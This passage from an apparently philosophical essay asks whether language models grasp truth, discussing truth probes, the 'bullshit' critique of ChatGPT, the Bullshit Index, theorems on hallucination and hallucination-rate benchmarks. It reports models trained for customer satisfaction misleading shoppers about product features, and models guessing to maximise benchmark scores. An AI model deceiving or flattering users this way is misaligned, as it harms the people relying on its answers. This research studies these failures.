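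Atomic propositions are also supposed to be independent of one another, but some simple propositions are not. If a spot is red all over, it cannot also be green all over. Wittgenstein gave up atomic propositions partly because of cases like this. Mácha replies that independence can be an engineering ideal, with a higher level of the system handling the connections between propositions. That level would have to keep a great many propositions consistent. Somebody who learns that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome should also change her mind about which airport is nearest to it, and a model that kept the two facts separate would be easy to edit but incoherent.

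### The argument from Tarski

A different argument appeals to logic instead of to how models represent meaning. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot contain a predicate that applies to all and only its own true sentences. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, applies the same reasoning to truth probes. He asks what a probe should output for this sentence:

*The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE.*

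If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence describes the probe's output incorrectly, so it is false and the probe is wrong. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence describes the output correctly, so it is true and the probe is wrong again. Neither more training nor a more complicated probe can help. Jansma concludes that no probe can capture truth exactly for a language that can describe the probe and its outputs, as English can.

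He tried this on the small model Qwen3.5-4B. A probe trained on 120 sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, and its only mistakes were on sentences about arithmetic. It also correctly classified "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself but is plainly true. Its outputs followed no sensible pattern on sentences about its own score.

Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 helps with the simplest paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has the value x, it should also have the value 1 − x, and these are equal when x is 0.5. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0.

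The result rules out a perfect detector but does not limit how accurate an imperfect one can be. A probe could be right about every sentence that does not concern its own output, including those about glue, and the proof would still hold. Jansma himself says that truth probes are useful and work surprisingly well in simple cases.

Mácha discusses a similar mathematical proof that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. He accepts the proof but doubts that it explains much, since models also hallucinate on tasks that have nothing to do with self-reference. Infinitely many inputs can still be a tiny fraction of all possible inputs.

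People are in the same position as the probe. Suppose Anna reads the sentence "Anna will never judge this sentence to be true." If she judges it true, she is wrong, and if she never does, the sentence is true and she has missed it. Nobody would conclude from this that Anna has no notion of true and false.

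## Lacking a notion of truth and being indifferent to it

A language model might be able to tell true from false and still give false answers, because its training did little to make its answers depend on the difference. So an absurd answer may not be a sign that the model cannot tell them apart, which is how the argument from failure treats it. Philosophers who suspect something like this have borrowed the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished it from lying in his 1986 essay "On Bullshit."

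### Liars and bullshitters

On the traditional definition, a liar states something he believes to be false and intends his listener to believe it. He therefore needs a view about what is true, but Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading writes whatever will sound knowledgeable, and some of it may be correct. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that the bullshitter, unlike the liar, need not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them, but does misrepresent what he is up to. The student seems to be reporting what a book says when he is trying to get a good mark.

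The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. They call it hard bullshit when the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, as in the student's essay, and soft bullshit when there is no such intention. Humphries writes in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that Frankfurt sometimes seems to mean one and sometimes the other.

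Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text, since it was built to continue a passage in a likely way. They accept that true sentences are often likely ones, so a chatbot may do better than chance, but so does a skilled human bullshitter. They conclude that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. Like the argument from construction, theirs doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes.

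"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more cautious about hard bullshit than about soft bullshit. It holds that training, which resembles artificial selection, gives the program the function of seeming like a normal conversational partner. If such a function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is. The paper admits that this argument requires controversial assumptions about minds.

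The claim about design describes pre-training better than post-training, in which developers also reward answers that a program has verified as correct. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also objected to the word "hallucination", partly because it encourages people to try to fix chatbots by connecting them to better sources. They said this did not work very well, but that claim is less convincing now, since giving GPT-4o an accurate document doubled its score in *ClashEval*.

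### Whether disregard requires recognition

Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise the objection that a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertions. This makes the label less silly, but it also shows that they use "indifferent" to mean only that a system has no concern for truth, whatever the reason.

People who call language models indifferent to truth often mean that the models disregard it. But a driver who goes through a red light disregards its colour only if he can tell red from green. Jakub Mácha raises this objection, arguing that the models cannot disregard truth because they lack the concept. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also objects to applying Frankfurt's category of bullshit, which it calls "moral-linguistic", to these systems.

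Having no notion of truth and disregarding truth are therefore rival explanations of a false answer. Soft bullshit is compatible with both, so showing that ChatGPT produces it doesn't settle which is correct. Frankfurt's bullshitter need not know the truth about the matter at hand. The student, for example, has no idea what is in the book, but he has the general ability to tell true from false and could say that he hasn't read it if he had a reason to.

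The explanations also lead to different predictions. A fine might persuade the first driver to stop at red lights, but it wouldn't help the second see colours, although he might learn to go by the position of the lamp. Similarly, if a model can separate true from false but its answers don't depend on the difference, new incentives should make it more truthful without teaching it any new facts.

### The Bullshit Index

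Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference by comparing what a model tells a user with what it "believes". Their Bullshit Index (BI) is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Each statement has a probability p, the model's internal belief that the statement is true. The average of p is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of p is σ, and q is the proportion of statements the model claims are true. The result, r, is the correlation between belief and claim.

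Suppose a model gives four statements the probabilities in the first column below. The other columns show four ways it could describe them to a user.

| Internal belief | Honest | Flattering | Indifferent | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | True | True | False |
| 0.8 | True | True | False | False |
| 0.2 | False | True | False | True |
| 0.1 | False | False | True | True |
| **Correlation r** | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.99 |
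| **Bullshit Index** | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the flattering column, the average belief is 0.63 for the statements claimed to be true and 0.1 for the one claimed to be false. With σ = 0.354 and q = 0.75, the correlation is 0.65. The liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as the honest speaker's do, so both get the same low index, as Frankfurt's account requires.

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people like. In their simulated shop, the model had a list of each product's features, while the customer could see only the prices and asked about one feature. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had that feature, lacked it, or had nothing listed for it. They tested two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after training them for immediate customer satisfaction.

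When the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B made a positive claim about it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% after. When the list did not mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before the training, Llama 2 7B replied that the listing did not specify the screen type for two of the options. Afterwards, it suggested that those two might offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

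Raters now gave more than 80% of the answers the top rating. But paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, became nearly twice as damaging to customers' purchases. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, more than confused about it.

Prompts had a similar effect on larger models. When the researchers asked models to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made unverified claims about 26 and 27 percentage points more often. These figures are less certain than the shop results, because another language model identified the unverified claims, and people who did the same kind of labelling often disagreed.

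### Whether the index presupposes beliefs

Liang and colleagues measured the "internal belief" in this index without a truth probe, by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to the first token of its reply. A critic could say that they are comparing two outputs of the same text predictor and assuming that one of them is what the model really thinks. If so, the index relies on an assumption that the argument from failure rejects.

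The index does assume this if it is used as a definition of indifference. But the results are still informative if we ignore the word "belief". The index cannot exceed 1, so if it rose by 0.285, it must have started at 0.715 or less. The correlation between the model's probabilities and its claims was therefore at least 0.285 before the training. So the probabilities were not just noise, and the training weakened a real connection between them and what the model told customers.

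However, the correct answers were in the prompt. To give the right probability, the model only had to find "no smart TV features" in a list, which requires much less than a general distinction between true and false. The experiment shows that a model can have the relevant information and still give a false answer, so a false answer alone doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. But the experiment doesn't show that the model has a notion of truth in any demanding sense.

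The index also gives odd results when a model's claims hardly vary. If a model says "true" every time, there is no μ₀ and the index is undefined, even though a salesman who says yes to everything is obviously bullshitting. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but only on scenarios where the product had a known flaw. A perfectly honest model would have admitted the flaw every time, so its index would also be undefined. Those two values are therefore weak evidence that the models are indifferent to truth.

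### Why pre-training produces errors

Models write falsehoods even before anyone trains them to please users. Kalai and colleagues explain this by relating two tasks, generating a response and judging whether a response is valid. They prove that, if all the training text is free of errors,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The terms are:

- *err*: the probability that a response generated by the model is an error.
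- *err_iiv*: the model's error rate on an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half of the test consists of valid responses drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half consists of errors chosen at random. The model counts as accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|.
- *|V|* and *|E|*: the numbers of plausible responses that are valid and erroneous.
- *δ*: a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the responses it accepts and the total probability of those same responses in the training distribution.

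When there are many questions, |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any one question and |E| the smallest number of errors.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 60% of the people it is asked about. For everyone else, it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates of an ordinary year. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".

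For an unfamiliar person, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 40% of the valid half of the test and none of the other half, so err_iiv is 0.2. Since δ is 0 in this example, the theorem implies that the model must generate errors at least 2 × 0.2 − 2/364 = 39.5% of the time. The actual rate is 40% × 364/365, or 39.9%.

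This model classifies badly because it doesn't know certain dates, not because it lacks a notion of truth. Kalai and colleagues show that such ignorance is hard to avoid for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. The result extends a theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

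The argument from failure depends on the reverse inference, from many generated errors to poor classification, and the theorem doesn't support it. Suppose a model gives someone's real birthday a probability of 9% and each of the 364 wrong dates 0.25%. It classifies the dates perfectly, accepting the right one and rejecting the rest. But software that picks dates at random according to these probabilities will be wrong 91% of the time. It would always be right if it picked the most probable date instead.

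That model is badly calibrated, with a δ of 0.91, and pre-training tends to keep δ small. But the inference is still invalid for models that are well calibrated in this sense. Suppose a model gives 10% probability to the right date and 90% to one wrong date, as could happen with a single popular misconception. It accepts both dates and correctly rejects the other 363, so err_iiv is only 0.14% and δ is 0, yet it generates an error 90% of the time.

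However, the theorem can support an inference from a model's success. If a model generates errors 9% of the time on questions like these and has a δ of 0.01, its err_iiv can be at most about 5.3%, so its probabilities must separate valid from invalid responses fairly well. A critic could still object that these are only probabilities of text.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most tests used to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while saying "I don't know" has none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular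 benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one might give partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% confident expects to lose a point by answering, so it should decline, while one that is 95% confident expects to gain half a point.

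This explanation fits indifference to truth better than it fits a missing notion of truth. Changing the scoring would help only if a model could already tell its good guesses from its bad ones to some extent. Otherwise, a penalty for wrong answers could make it decline more often, but it would withhold right and wrong answers alike. Kalai and colleagues support their account with theory and a review of benchmarks, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

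### Whether models recognise what they don't know

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she predicts a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues reprint results from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning. The pre-trained model contained information about which answers were doubtful, and later training made its probabilities a poorer guide to that information.

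Models can also give false answers when told to answer only if they know. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Calibration alone is weak evidence of a notion of truth. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance every day is well calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Researchers also need to know whether a model is more confident on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

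The testing company Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The figures below are for the version introduced in October 2026. They come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and, for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, from Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

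| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% that it did not get right.

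How much a model knows doesn't determine how often it guesses. Fable and Astra had the highest and second-highest accuracy, yet on more than half of the questions they didn't get right, both gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, rarely guessed. A low rate of guessing means little without good accuracy, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%.

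Gemini 4 Carbon had both. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it led all models on this test when Google released it in October. A model that declined questions at random would be unlikely to do that. For example, a model that answered every question and got 70% right would have a net score of 40. To reduce its hallucination rate to 11% by declining at random, it would have to decline about 71% of the questions, which would lower its net score to 12. Carbon must have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong.

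The spread also suggests that guessing depends on choices developers make. Carbon's rate was 4% at one effort setting and 11% at another. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that, on an older set of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor Gemini 3 Pro's. If frequent guessing were unavoidable in systems built to predict text, such large differences between similar systems would be surprising. But these comparisons don't isolate the cause, since two versions of a model usually differ in many ways.

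A high hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model cannot recognise a doubtful answer. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has an even chance on each of the other 40. If it declines those 40, its hallucination rate is 0%. If it attempts them all, it will get about 20 right and 20 wrong, and its rate will be 100%, although its knowledge and its awareness of its uncertainty are the same. Its net score is about 60 either way, because this test deducts only one point for a mistake. Guessing raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50% confident, so Fable's willingness to guess may be a reasonable policy under these rules.

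Researchers could require each model to answer the questions it had declined. If it did much worse on those than on the ones it had chosen to answer, it must have had some way of recognising what it didn't know. They could also vary the penalty for mistakes and see whether the model dropped its least reliable answers first. Even a good result might only show that a model recognises unfamiliar names and topics. And because AA-Omniscience tests what models know, a low rate on it would not show that a model could reject a web page's advice to put glue on pizza.
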